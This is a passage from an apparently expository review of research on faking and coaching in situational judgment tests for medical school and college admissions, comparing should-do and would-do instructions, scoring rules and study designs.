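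People who faked more on persistence and on organising their work received better ratings, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26, but the correlation for assertiveness was only 0.07. The pattern was the opposite in Peeters and Lievens's results, where students with worse grades gained more.

With 92 people, the observed correlation of 0.28 is consistent with a true correlation from about 0.08 to 0.46. A large difference between the two scores can also arise because someone answered modestly when asked to be honest, not because they exaggerated when faking. Ingold and colleagues acknowledge that people who present themselves well to recruiters may do the same with their supervisors. Supervisors' ratings would then partly reflect that self-presentation, and faking could appear to predict good work even if it doesn't.

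Other studies of personality tests have found mixed effects of faking on prediction. Ingold and colleagues cite one by Blickle and colleagues in which applicants' scores predicted job performance better than the scores of a separate honest group did. In another, by Peterson and colleagues, people who faked more also admitted to more counterproductive behaviour at work, and faking made conscientiousness scores a poorer predictor of that behaviour. In *Self-Presentation in Selection Settings* (2020), an index of self-presentation derived from personality tests improved predictions beyond the tests' usual scores in three samples.

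Studies may disagree partly because they try to predict different outcomes. In *Tell me sweet little lies*, Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) compared honest and faked interviews and concluded that whether faking harms validity depends on the outcome being predicted. Making a good impression may help more with supervisors' ratings than with exam results.

### Working out what a test rewards

Researchers have studied the proposed skill directly, under the name "ability to identify criteria". It means how accurately people being evaluated perceive what is being judged. Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, explain how researchers measure it. After an interview or a group exercise, candidates write down what they think the assessors were rating, and trained raters score each guess from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match).

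Across the studies reviewed, people who were better at guessing what a selection procedure assessed also performed better in it, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49. In one study, this ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Once the researchers controlled for it, performance in an assessment centre no longer significantly predicted those ratings. The ability correlates only modestly with cognitive ability (0.20 to 0.30).

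If the ability to work out the criteria contributes to prediction, telling all candidates the criteria should make a procedure less valid. Kleinmann and colleagues describe two experiments in which it did. In one, performance in an assessment centre correlated 0.62 with performance in a second one when candidates had to guess the criteria, and 0.34 when they knew them. In the other, ratings of directiveness in a flight simulation correlated with pilots' own reports of their directiveness in the cockpit a year later at 0.43 when pilots had to guess the criteria, and at –0.02 when they knew them. An SJT whose best answers are common knowledge would likewise leave candidates little to work out, and coaching could remove the need to work out the rest.

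Evidence from SJTs themselves is mixed. Reznik, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Does understanding what a test measures make a difference*, gave 391 people 55 items drawn from five SJTs and found that those who identified the criteria scored only slightly better. In a second study, 491 people took a teamwork SJT. The correlation between identifying the criteria and scoring well was small when the instructions presented the test as low-stakes and absent when they presented it as high-stakes. This fits poorly with the view that applicants succeed by working out what the test measures, because high stakes should give them the most reason to try.

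Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert (2023) found a stronger link in *The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria*. They gave 136 students and 154 employees in China an eight-item would-do SJT on cooperativeness and asked after each item which quality it measured. People who identified the quality in more of the items scored higher on the SJT, with standardised regression coefficients of about 0.3 in both groups. This ability also explained an extra 4% to 5% of the variance in how well colleagues thought participants worked with others. However, "cooperativeness" was the correct answer for all eight items, so someone who guessed it once and repeated it could get full marks for identifying the quality. Cooperative people may also be quicker to see a situation as calling for cooperation.

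Peeters and Lievens's faking group offers another test of this view, because they asked those students to choose whatever would make the best impression. A high faked score therefore showed that a student could tell which answers scored well, yet these scores barely correlated with grades. This ability could still help in other areas, since Peeters and Lievens note that success at university also involves interpersonal skill and leadership, which grades may not capture. Their students were also already enrolled rather than competing for a place.

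Their experiment also leaves out the choice to fake, because they told everyone in the faking group to do it. Differences between those students therefore reflect how well they faked, whereas real applicants also differ in how willing they are to fake. If the most willing are also the most eager to succeed, their higher scores might partly reflect motivation that later helps them get good grades. However, Schmit and Ryan, whose work Peeters and Lievens cite, found in 1992 that a test predicted grades less well among students who had an incentive to misrepresent themselves.

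## Should-do and would-do questions when admission is at stake

The experiments that compared should-do with would-do questions took place in laboratories, where no job or university place depended on the answers. The 2007 meta-analysis by McDaniel, Hartman, Whetzel and Grubb has the same weakness. It linked should-do scores more closely to cognitive ability and would-do scores more closely to personality. It also found that the instructions made little difference to how well an SJT predicted job performance, but Oostrom, De Soete and Lievens (2015) point out in *Situational judgment testing* that most of the studies behind that finding tested people who already held the job. Buyse (2011), in *The use of Situational Judgment Tests in Admission to Higher Education*, counts 114 of the 118 studies as concurrent, meaning that researchers collected test scores and performance ratings at about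 the same time.

The meta-analysis also drew largely on tests that differed in both content and instructions, so the items themselves could explain part of any difference. To find out whether the instructions matter in admissions, researchers had to give real applicants the same items with different instructions.

### Two views of what applicants do

One view, based on McDaniel and Nguyen's distinction, is that knowledge (should-do) instructions prevent faking, so a university that uses would-do questions in admissions takes a risk it could easily avoid.

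On the other view, applicants turn every SJT into a knowledge test by answering would-do questions with what they think they should do. HumRRO, an American research organisation that designs tests, assumes this when it advises test developers to use should-do questions in high-stakes settings.

Both views imply that would-do scores rise when something is at stake while should-do scores stay roughly the same, so a narrower gap between the scores doesn't show which view is right. The views differ on how much the gap narrows and on what the scores then measure.

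| In a high-stakes setting | If knowledge instructions prevent faking and would-do questions invite it | If applicants turn every SJT into a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean scores | Would-do scores rise by an amount that depends on how many applicants fake, and how well | Would-do scores match should-do scores |
| Correlation with cognitive ability | Higher for should-do questions | The same for both |
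| Correlation with later performance | Higher for should-do questions, if faking harms prediction | The same for both |

### The same test with two instructions

In *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, Lievens, Sackett and Buyse gave the same SJT content to 2,184 candidates competing for medical school admission, randomly assigning them to either knowledge or behavioural-tendency instructions.

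The two groups' mean scores did not differ meaningfully. If the groups were about equal in size, each had nearly 1,100 people, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.08 standard deviations. A true gap of even a fifth of a standard deviation would have been easy to detect. In low-stakes research, should-do questions generally produce higher scores than would-do questions. In the 2005 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the gap among honest students was roughly one standard deviation.

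The item about the overloaded student shows how the gap could disappear. In a research study, someone asked the would-do question might admit to going out with friends and score zero. With a university place at stake, she marks the planning option instead and earns the same point as a candidate asked the should-do question.

To compare the applicants with the laboratory students more exactly, let *K* be the score a person gets by naming the best answers, *T* the score she would get by truthfully reporting what she would do, and *p* the share of the difference that she closes when she wants to impress. Her would-do score is then *T* + *p*(*K* – *T*), which is (1 – *p*)(*K* – *T*) below her should-do score. The students who answered honestly first in the 2005 experiment closed just over a third of the difference when they faked, so *p* was about 0.36. If the medical candidates' honest gap was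 also about one standard deviation, and less than a fifth of a standard deviation remained, *p* must have been above 0.8. Real applicants would then have used far more of what they knew than students who were told to fake.

That calculation depends on the gap between honest answers to the two instructions, which Lievens, Sackett and Buyse could not observe because they tested only candidates. On an SJT where most people would do what they think best, *K* and *T* are nearly equal, so the two instructions produce similar means whether or not anyone fakes.

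A high *p* doesn't have to mean dishonesty either. Most medical school candidates have never been responsible for a patient, so a candidate may have no habits to report and sincerely predict that she will do whatever seems best. Others may skim the instruction and look for the right answer because the rest of the exam has right answers. In both cases, the candidate answers a would-do question as if it were a should-do question.

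### Equal averages, different scores

The should-do scores correlated more highly with cognitive ability than the would-do scores did, as in low-stakes research. If every candidate had answered the would-do questions as if they were should-do questions, the two correlations would have been the same, apart from chance. With groups of this size, two correlations have to differ by about 0.08 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so at least some candidates seem to have treated the two kinds of question differently.

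A minority of honest candidates would not be enough to explain this. Suppose one candidate in ten answered the would-do questions truthfully and scored one standard deviation lower as a result. The mean across all candidates would fall by only 0.1 standard deviations. A correlation with ability of 0.28, the meta-analysis's figure for should-do questions, would fall only to about 0.27, unless the honest candidates were also unusually able.

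It seems more plausible that many candidates departed from their own idea of the best answer on a few items, and that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. One candidate might lose a point by avoiding the ideal response because claiming it would sound false. Another might misjudge which response is best but gain a point because their usual behavior matches the key. The average scores for the two questions could then agree even though different people would score highest on each.

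Lievens, Sackett and Buyse found no difference in criterion-related validity between should-do and would-do questions. This fits the view that applicants answer would-do questions as knowledge questions, and it is evidence against the idea that would-do questions become useless once people have a reason to fake. In Peeters and Lievens's experiment, the correlation with grades was 0.24 lower among fakers than among honest students. If faking by real candidates had lowered the validity of would-do scores that much and left should-do scores unaffected, Lievens, Sackett and Buyse's sample should have been large enough to show it. They could have missed a difference of 0.1 or less, especially since rejected candidates have no medical school results to predict.

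The two versions could be equally valid and still both predict less well among applicants than among people with nothing to gain. Buyse cites a 2001 meta-analysis in which the average correlation with job performance, after statistical corrections, was 0.35 in concurrent studies and 0.18 in studies that tested people first and measured their performance later. Faking may be one reason for the difference, since the second design is closer to real selection. But the delay alone could weaken the correlation, because people and jobs change in the meantime.

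In low-stakes research, would-do questions have sometimes predicted outcomes better than should-do questions. Ployhart and Ehrhart (2003), in *Be Careful What You Ask for*, compared six versions of an SJT that differed only in their instructions. They gave 486 people one version each, and several weeks later had 231 people complete all six. Correlations between would-do and should-do scores were fairly low, and the would-do versions predicted the outcomes, which included ratings by participants and their peers, substantially better.

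Self-ratings favour would-do questions because someone who describes herself as organised on the test will probably do so again when she rates herself. The peer ratings do not have this problem. An honest account of what someone usually does may well contain information that a judgment about the best action lacks, and applicants would remove that information by answering would-do questions with what they should do. If so, the two kinds of question were equally valid among medical candidates because would-do questions had lost an advantage. However, the 2007 meta-analysis found little difference in validity between the instructions among people who mostly had no reason to fake, so the advantage that Ployhart and Ehrhart found may be specific to their test and outcomes.

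### Doctors in training and doctors applying

To see whether stakes close the gap, researchers need a low-stakes group that takes the same test. Zhang, Cullen and Sackett (2021) made this comparison in *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance in operational selection*, using an SJT with both should-do and would-do instructions. They compared 946 medical residents (qualified doctors in specialist training), who took the test for their professional development, with 275 applicants to residency programmes, who took it as part of their application.

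Zhang and colleagues found that scores on the same type of question were higher in the selection setting, and that scores within the same setting were lower on would-do questions than on should-do questions. The difference between should-do and would-do scores was larger among the residents than among the applicants.

This last result is a statistical interaction. If the gap between should-do and would-do scores is smaller among applicants than among residents, the applicants' advantage over residents must be greater on would-do questions by exactly the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that residents average 80 on should-do questions and 70 on would-do questions, while applicants average 82 and 78. The gap is 10 points for residents and 4 for applicants, a difference of 6. The applicants' advantage is 2 points on should-do questions and 8 on would-do questions, also a difference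 of 6.

Both views of applicants predict this pattern. It also includes a gap between should-do and would-do scores that exists when little is at stake and shrinks when a job depends on the result, which the 2009 experiment lacked. The pattern does not show whether applicants also inflated their should-do answers, because overall scores could be higher in selection if would-do scores alone rose a lot or if both rose moderately.

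Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference between the settings as faking. But doctors were not randomly assigned to be residents or applicants, and the two groups differ in more than their motives.

Residents have already passed selection and have more clinical experience, and both should raise their scores. The applicants still scored higher, so these advantages cannot explain the result, and they may make the effect of the stakes look smaller than it is.

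Residents with nothing to lose may have hurried, and careless answers lower scores. But someone who answers at random does equally badly on should-do and would-do questions, so carelessness should shrink the gap between the two scores. The gap was larger among the residents, so carelessness might help explain their lower scores but not the interaction.

Experience is a more serious problem because it could produce the observed interaction without faking. A resident who has worked many understaffed night shifts thinks it best to have a long conversation with a worried family, but she knows how often she skips it. An applicant who has seen less of such shifts may sincerely expect to have the conversation every time. The two would give the same should-do answers but different would-do answers.

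A ceiling effect might also contribute. If residents already scored close to the maximum on should-do questions, applicants could not score much higher on those, but they could still do so on would-do questions. To rule out experience as the cause, researchers would have to test the same people with and without something at stake, leaving too little time between the tests for them to learn much.

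### What an admissions office gains from either question

The two studies fully support neither view of applicants. High stakes bring would-do scores closer to should-do scores, but the two versions are still not interchangeable. Because neither study measured the same applicants' should-do answers when nothing was at stake, the claim that should-do instructions prevent faking still rests mainly on laboratory experiments.

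Should-do and would-do questions produce the same means and validity, but they affect honest candidates differently. A candidate loses nothing by answering a should-do question honestly. On a would-do question, a candidate who truthfully admits to less than ideal conduct competes with others who don't. In the earlier example, one candidate in ten is honest and scores a standard deviation lower for it. Suppose the university admits the top quarter. If scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of the honest candidates get in, compared with 27% of the rest. This would barely affect the overall mean or a comparison of validity. Fairness to honest candidates is therefore a better argument for should-do questions than any difference in average scores.

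Applicants also think would-do questions are somewhat easier to cheat on than should-do questions. De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of response instructions and response format on applicant perceptions*, surveyed 372 people who had applied to a Dutch medical school and were still waiting for a selection decision. Each saw two sample SJT items in one of four versions and rated how easy it would be to cheat on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.33 for would-do questions and 4.92 for should-do questions, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Both averages are well above the middle of the scale, so these applicants thought people could cheat on should-do questions too. They may have been thinking of applicants who guess what the examiners want, which should-do questions do nothing to prevent. The answer format mattered about as much as the instruction.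 Applicants thought it was easier to cheat when they had to pick one response (5.31) than when they had to rate them all (4.94).

Universities add SJTs to their exams largely to learn about qualities that ability tests miss, such as integrity and interpersonal skill. Should-do questions work against this aim because they test knowledge, which makes the SJT more like an ability test. HumRRO's guidance recommends would-do questions for measuring non-cognitive qualities such as personality, but a medical school that wants to assess its applicants' integrity has that aim in a high-stakes setting.

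The stronger link with ability may also affect who gets in, because Oostrom and colleagues report that SJTs which depend more on cognitive ability show larger score differences between ethnic groups. White test takers in the United States outscore black test takers on SJTs by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, and small gaps are one of the main reasons for using these tests. Switching to should-do questions could widen the gaps, although presenting the situations on video might offset some of the increase by reducing the amount of reading. In the Dutch survey, however, applicants from ethnic minorities preferred should-do questions to would-do questions, while majority applicants showed no such preference. Minority applicants may therefore be at a greater disadvantage with the questions they prefer.

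## The same applicants before and during selection

Testing whether should-do instructions prevent faking in real selection requires giving the same applicants the same questions with and without an admission decision at stake. *Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting* (2019) comes close to this. De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues gave an SJT with should-do instructions to 317 applicants to a Dutch medical school at an orientation day, and gave them the same questions again three months later, on the day of the admission tests.

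On selection day, the applicants also sat tests of mathematics, logical reasoning and understanding of a video lecture, which helped decide who got in. The SJT counted on neither day, and applicants knew this because ethics rules did not allow the researchers to mislead them. The two days therefore differed more in atmosphere than in what applicants could gain from the SJT, which probably weakened the urge to fake but may not have removed it. De Leng and colleagues point to a 2017 study by Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro, who found large differences between research and admission settings on several questionnaires, even though applicants knew the questionnaires would not count.

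De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2018), in *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection*, had developed the SJT to measure integrity. They based the scenarios on unprofessional conduct that staff had seen among medical students. In one, John learns that Mary has a copy of next week's exam paper. She has already sold it to other students and offers him a look. The options, in paraphrase, are:

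- look at it, since anyone would;
- don't look, since he has no right to;
- look at it and keep quiet;
- don't look, and tell the teacher.

The test taker rates how appropriate each action would be for John, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate). Every scenario has two desirable options, written to express sincerity, fairness or modesty, and two undesirable ones, written to express self-serving thinking such as blaming others. The applicants rated ten scenarios on both days, which gives 40 ratings to compare.

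### Three ways to score a rating

The experts were young doctors training as general practitioners. Between 18 and 23 of them rated each option, and their average rating was the scoring key. As an invented example, suppose their ratings averaged 5.2 for telling the teacher and 1.8 for looking at the paper. One applicant rates these options 6 and 1, and another rates them 5 and 2.

Raw consensus scoring adds up the distances between an applicant's ratings and the experts' averages, then reverses the total so that a higher score is better. The first applicant's ratings of 6 and 1 are each 0.8 from the experts' averages, for a total of 1.6, while the second applicant's ratings of 5 and 2 are each 0.2 away, for a total of 0.4. The second applicant therefore scores higher, although both agree about what John should do.

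The first applicant may even agree with more of the experts. The average could be 5.2 if, out of 20 experts, ten chose 6, six chose 5, two chose 4 and two chose 3. An applicant who chose 6 would then agree with half the experts but be further from the key than one who chose 5. A group's average reaches the end of the scale only if every member chooses the end point, so raw scoring favours people who give moderate ratings. On another test, Cullen, Sackett and Lievens (2006), in *Threats to the operational use of situational judgment tests*, found that people could gain more than a standard deviation just by avoiding the end points.

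Standardised consensus scoring removes this advantage by first expressing each rating relative to the person's other ratings. A rating *x* becomes (*x* – *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the average of the person's ratings and *s* is their standard deviation. Both applicants have an average of 3.5. The standard deviation is 2.5 for the ratings of 6 and 1, and 1.5 for the ratings of 5 and 2, so both pairs become 1 and –1 and the applicants get the same score.

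Dichotomous consensus scoring divides the scale in half and gives one point for each rating on the same side as the experts' average. The applicants tie here too, with two points each.

| Ratings | Total distance under raw scoring | Ratings after standardising | Points under dichotomous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 1.6 | 1 and –1 | 2 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.4 | 1 and –1 | 2 |

### More extreme ratings and opposite results

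The applicants gave more extreme ratings on selection day. They chose an end point of the scale, 1 or 6, for 52.5% of the options at the orientation day and 61.4% on selection day. That is an increase of three or four of the 40 ratings, with an effect size of 0.46. Earlier research on personality tests had also linked faking with extreme responding.

The scoring rule determined whether the applicants' scores rose or fell. Their raw scores fell by 0.23 standard deviations, but their standardised scores rose by 0.25 and their dichotomous scores by 0.28. A researcher who had calculated only raw scores would have concluded that the applicants did slightly worse on selection day and showed no sign of faking.

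An example with four options shows how the same change in ratings can lower one score and raise another. Suppose the experts' averages are 5.2 for both desirable options and 1.8 for both undesirable ones. An applicant rates the four options 4, 5, 2 and 3 at the orientation day, and 6, 6, 1 and 1 on selection day. Her total distance from the experts' averages grows from 2.8 to 3.2, so her raw score falls. Standardising turns the experts' averages into 1, 1, –1 and –1. Her orientation-day ratings become roughly 0.4, 1.3, –1.3 and –0.4, a total distance of about 1.8, and her selection-day ratings become 1, 1, –1 and –1, an exact match. She now distinguishes the good options from the bad ones as consistently as the experts did, but her raw score falls because her ratings are more extreme than their averages.

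Her dichotomous score stays the same, because all her ratings were on the right side from the start. An applicant gains a point under that rule only by crossing the middle of the scale, which is easiest on ambiguous options. If the experts' average is 4 and an applicant moves from 3 to 6, she gains a dichotomous point even though her distance from the key grows from 1 to 2, so the point is weak evidence of better judgment. De Leng and colleagues report that 11 of the 40 options had expert averages between 2.5 and 4.5, and they suspect that such options explain part of the rise.

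Among individual applicants, those whose use of the end points increased most tended to fall on raw scores (a correlation of –0.47) and to gain on standardised scores (0.45) and dichotomous scores (0.38). Standardising removes the effects of a person's rating habits within one sitting, but evidently not the effects of a change in those habits between sittings. The correlations do not prove that extreme ratings caused the gains, because an applicant who had become surer of the right answers would both use the end points more and agree with the experts more.

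Score changes varied widely between applicants, with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, as implied by the reported *t* value for the standardised scores, compared with an average gain of 1.0. If the changes followed a bell curve, about two in five applicants scored lower on selection day than they had three months earlier. Some of the variation is measurement error, but the average gain does not describe how most applicants' scores changed.

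De Leng and colleagues trusted the standardised and dichotomous scores more than the raw scores, partly because they were more closely related to honesty-humility, a trait that covers being sincere, fair and unassuming. After selection day but before the decisions came out, 171 of the 317 applicants completed a questionnaire on this trait. Raw SJT scores from the two days correlated –0.01 and –0.12 with it, neither distinguishable from zero. Standardised scores correlated 0.17 and 0.24, and dichotomous scores 0.13 and 0.25. These correlations are low for a test of integrity, but a raw score unrelated to honesty is a poor basis for judging whether anyone faked.

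### Good options and bad options

Scores rose more on desirable options than on undesirable ones. The rises were 0.46 and 0.04 respectively under dichotomous scoring, and 0.27 and 0.15 under standardised scoring. Extreme ratings also increased more on desirable options (0.50) than on undesirable ones (0.32). The researchers had expected applicants to fake more on the undesirable options. In an earlier survey by Donovan, Dwight and Hurtz, more people admitted to playing down their faults in job applications than to exaggerating their strengths.

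Applicants had less room to improve on the undesirable options, because most already rated them as the experts did. At the orientation day, they put 18.8 of the 20 undesirable options on the experts' side of the scale, compared with 17.6 of the 20 desirable ones. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because by selection day they had closed about a third of the remaining gap on desirable options and only about 6% of it on undesirable ones. They hadn't started closer to the end of the scale on undesirable options either, since De Leng and colleagues found the distances almost equal.

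A more likely explanation is that people agree more about what is wrong than about what is right. Nearly every applicant knows that John should not look at the exam paper. Whether he should report Mary depends more on personal style, so applicants have more room to adjust their answers. Many applicants seem to have changed their ratings of the undesirable options from "inappropriate" to "very inappropriate" without changing their minds about any of them. About four fifths of the fall in raw scores came from these options.

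The undesirable options also contained nearly all the information about honesty. Standardised scores on them correlated 0.22 with honesty-humility on the orientation day and 0.30 on selection day, while the correlations for desirable options were 0.07 and 0.08. In the 2018 study, which included 57 scenarios, scores on the undesirable options were also more strongly related to two of four other measures of integrity than scores on the desirable options. A medical school that scored only the undesirable options would therefore remove most of the inflation and lose little information about honesty.

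### Faking or a second attempt?

The applicants had seen the questions before, so their scores might have risen on selection day even if nothing had been at stake. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the order for half of their students, but a medical school can't do that with its applicants. De Leng and colleagues instead used a comparison group of 274 applicants who saw the SJT for the first time on selection day.

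| Measure | Repeaters, orientation day | Repeaters, selection day | New test takers, selection day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ratings | 52.5% | 61.4% | 56.3% |
| Raw score | 121.94 | 120.22 | 119.83 |
| Standardised score | 84.31 | 85.33 | 84.03 |
| Dichotomous score (out of 40) | 36.38 | 37.21 | 36.29 |

On selection day, the repeaters outscored the new test takers by 0.27 standard deviations under both standardised and dichotomous scoring. Both groups had the same reason to fake, so something else must explain the difference, which is as large as the supposed faking effect.

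The calculation used for the 2005 experiment also works here if *f* is the number of points that the selection setting adds and *s* is the number that a second sitting adds. The repeaters' standardised scores rose by 1.02 points between the two days, so *f* + *s* = 1.02. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the repeaters' lead on selection day gives *s* = 1.30, so *f* = –0.28. People who first took the test on selection day did no better than people who first took it at the orientation day. The dichotomous scores give *f* = –0.09, which leads to the same conclusion. Comparing first sittings in the experiments by Nguyen and George also showed little or no faking of should-do questions.

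The extreme ratings may be an exception. First-time test takers chose an end point of the scale for 56.3% of options on selection day and 52.5% on the orientation day, so 3.8 of the 8.9 extra percentage points remain. By the usual calculation, this difference is slightly too small to be statistically significant.

Scores on the two kinds of option also moved in opposite directions. Compared with first-time test takers at the orientation day, those on selection day scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on desirable options under dichotomous scoring and about 0.2 lower on undesirable ones. That would happen if they rated both desirable and undesirable conduct as somewhat more appropriate, whereas someone faking integrity would be expected to rate undesirable conduct as less appropriate.

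The two groups probably weren't alike, though all of this assumes they were. The repeaters had chosen to attend a voluntary orientation day, and they were slightly younger and more often women. Their scores also varied less. Even at their first sitting, the standard deviation of their standardised scores was 4.4, compared with 5.5 among the new test takers, so the new group may have included more people who answered carelessly. If the repeaters would have scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the new test takers even without practice, then practice had no effect and the whole rise could be faking.

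Under standardised scoring, repeaters who later volunteered for the personality questionnaire scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on selection day than those who did not. The two groups had not differed significantly at the orientation day. The keenest applicants seem to have raised their scores most when the setting became serious. They may have exaggerated their standards or read the questions more carefully.

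In the Belgian experiment by Peeters and Lievens, faking made answers less consistent and weakened the SJT's correlations with personality. Here, by contrast, the internal consistency of the dichotomous scores rose from 0.72 to 0.83, and the correlations with honesty-humility rose slightly. Familiarity with the format would explain both changes, because people who understand a test make fewer accidental errors. But the applicants completed the honesty questionnaire while they were still waiting for a decision. Those who made themselves look good on the SJT may have done the same on the questionnaire, which would raise the correlation without making either measure more accurate.

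Studies of personality tests also suggest that practice plays some part. De Leng and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Ellingson, Sackett and Connelly of people who completed a personality inventory both for selection and for their own development, in either order. Scores changed more when the low-stakes development sitting came first. This is the expected pattern if practice raises scores, because practice adds to the effect of high stakes when selection comes second and counteracts it when selection comes first.

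The practical way to separate faking from the effect of a second sitting would be to give another group the SJT twice with nothing at stake and subtract their gain. Without such a group, the study provides better evidence for an upper limit on faking than for faking itself. If a second sitting did not lower scores, the selection setting added at most about 0.28 standard deviations. A second sitting did lower should-do scores in the 2005 experiment, but the researchers had told those students to answer differently. The applicants received no such instruction and sat the test again three months later, so they had little reason to change good answers.

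Even this limit may be too low for an SJT that decides admission. Applicants who know the test is only for research have no reason to risk a false answer, but they may work much harder at it when admission depends on the result.

### Applicants compared with employees

Other researchers have looked for faking by comparing job applicants with people who already hold the job. De Leng and colleagues list two published studies of this kind, both with would-do questions, that found opposite results. In a 2003 study by Ployhart, Weekley, Holtz and Kemp, applicants outscored employees by 0.88 standard deviations on a paper SJT and by 0.59 on a web-based one. In a 2004 study by Weekley, Ployhart and Harold, applicants scored 0.60 standard deviations lower than employees.

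Taken at face value, the 2004 result would mean that wanting a job makes people give worse answers. More likely, other differences between the groups outweighed any faking, a problem that also affects such comparisons on personality tests. If *F* is the amount that faking adds to applicants' scores, *E* the amount that extra effort adds, *H* the advantage that employees have because the employer selected them, and *X* the advantage they have from experience, then

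applicants' average – employees' average = *F* + *E* – *H* – *X*.

If faking adds 0.5 standard deviations in both studies, effort would have to outweigh hiring and experience by 0.38 to produce the difference of 0.88, while hiring and experience would have to outweigh effort by 1.10 to produce the difference of –0.60. We cannot tell from the observed difference alone how large *F* is, or even whether it is above zero.

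Hiring can easily produce a gap of the necessary size. If scores on some measure follow a bell curve and an employer hires the top quarter of applicants on it, those hired average 1.27 standard deviations above the whole pool on that measure. If the measure correlates 0.4 with the SJT, they also average about 0.5 standard deviations above the pool on the SJT. That is enough to cancel out a faking effect of 0.5, even before the new employees gain any experience on the job. Hiring on the SJT itself would create a much larger gap.

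Direct evidence shows that employees are an unusual sample. *Subgroup differences in situational judgment test scores* (2020), which covered 37,530 applicants in all, reports that white applicants outscored black applicants by 0.66 standard deviations. The US figure of 0.38 given earlier comes from people who already held jobs. Hiring removes many low scorers from every group, so employees are more alike than applicants. The larger figure is the relevant one for an employer or university choosing among applicants, and it weakens the argument that SJTs keep group differences small.

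In the 2003 study, applicants' advantage over employees also varied with the testing format. The two groups of applicants had the same reason to fake, but their advantages differed by 0.29, slightly more than the rise in the Dutch study. People may answer differently on a screen, or different kinds of people may have applied where the company tested on screen.

Zhang and colleagues could partly check for such differences between groups because they used both should-do and would-do questions. The 2003 and 2004 studies used only would-do questions and had no such check.

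In 2000, Vasilopoulos, Reilly and Leaman avoided the problem of employees by comparing applicants with one another. They grouped applicants by familiarity with the job and by impression management, the tendency to present oneself in a favourable light. Applicants high in impression management outscored those low in it by 0.18 standard deviations if they knew little about the job, by 0.22 if they knew it moderately well, and by 0.73 if they knew it well. Wanting to impress may not help applicants much if they can't tell what the employer wants. This fits the earlier suggestion that familiarity helped the Belgian students fake a test about student life.

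These applicants were not randomly assigned to their groups either. Some people who score high on impression management, as on social desirability scales, may really be as considerate or dependable as they say, and those who also know the job well could give the best answers honestly. The figure of 0.73 may therefore reflect both successful faking and good judgment.

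## Teaching students how to beat two college admission tests

Applicants usually have to guess what an examiner rewards, but coaching can teach them much of it. American colleges faced the prospect of such coaching in the early 2000s, when psychologists were developing SJTs to supplement school grades and the SAT, a widely used entrance exam. Ramsay (2003), in *Score Inflation on Biodata and Situational Judgment Inventory Items*, warned that coaching would almost certainly follow if such a test counted towards admission. Cullen and colleagues tried coaching students for two of these tests while colleges were still considering whether to use them.

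The College Student Questionnaire (CSQ) came from the Rainbow Project, in which Robert Sternberg and his collaborators tried to improve on the SAT by also measuring practical and creative skills. Oswald, Schmitt, Ramsay and colleagues developed the Situational Judgment Inventory (SJI). Both tests describe situations from student life. On the CSQ, students rate each course of action on a scale and lose points for every step away from the average ratings in the key, as under the raw scoring rule in the Dutch study. On the SJI, they pick the actions they would be most and least likely to take, and gain points when their picks match the key.

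### A small gain and a small loss

Cullen and colleagues worked out strategies for raising scores on each test and taught them to undergraduates through video-based training. Two of the three researchers, Sackett and Lievens, later described the experiment in more detail with Stemig in *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*. They wrote that the training imitated commercial test preparation. For the CSQ, it covered what makes an answer good and included advice to avoid extreme ratings.

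Trained students scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than untrained students on the CSQ, but 0.22 lower on the SJI. If a college set the pass mark so that 25% of untrained students passed, about 33% of trained students would pass the CSQ and about 19% would pass the SJI. The gain on the CSQ is smaller than the third of a standard deviation that medical school applicants gained by taking an SJT a second time.

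Stemig and colleagues interpret the SJI result as showing no coaching effect, and a loss of 0.22 in one experiment is weak evidence that training lowers scores. But training could lower scores if students followed a rule of thumb where their own judgment was better. Suppose a student would pick the best option on 60% of the items unaided, but on only 50% by following a coach's rule. For every ten items on which she uses the rule instead of her own judgment, she can expect to lose one correct answer. In the 2005 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, students also seem to have lost points by changing answers that were already good.

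Undergraduates may have had little to learn about the right answers. In Quinn's *Expertise in Scoring Key Development*, graduate students, resident advisors (students who look after others in a hall of residence) and undergraduates judged the responses in an SJT of college performance, and their judgments were fairly similar. Coaching could still help students who know much less than their group, but a course that teaches a whole class the experts' views will mostly repeat what the students already believe.

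This makes the SJI result harder to reconcile with Peeters and Lievens's experiment. Their test was also about student life and asked students to pick what they would do, yet students told to fake gained 0.89. The reason may be that an instruction to fake gives people a motive to use what they know, whereas coaching gives them information. If the trained and untrained students were equally motivated to score well, the training could add only information, which most of them already had.

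Ramsay's experiment separately varied whether students had a reason to do well and whether they received coaching. It also varied whether they saw a warning against dishonest answers. The students were in their first year, most in their first semester, and so still similar to applicants. They took a situational judgment inventory (SJI) and a biodata test, which asks about past experiences and habits. Across the two tests, both motivation and coaching predicted performance. The biodata questions may account for much of the coaching effect, because students can raise their biodata scores by claiming more experience. The result therefore does not contradict the loss on the SJI.

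Ramsay also found that inflated scores predicted college outcomes no worse than other scores did. She tried to correct for inflation using three warning signs: claims to have had experiences that she had invented, an inflation index and high scores for impression management. None of the corrections improved the quality of the students who would have been selected. In Peeters and Lievens's study, by contrast, faking removed most of the correlation between scores and grades. The difference may be partly because Peeters and Lievens told a whole group to fake, whereas Ramsay's students decided for themselves how much to fake.

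### How a cautious answer beats a good one

Learning what the test makers count as a good answer helps on any SJT, but avoiding extreme ratings helps only where the scoring formula rewards moderation. Students can avoid extreme ratings without forming any view about the situation. On the CSQ, this habit alone could raise a score by more than a standard deviation.

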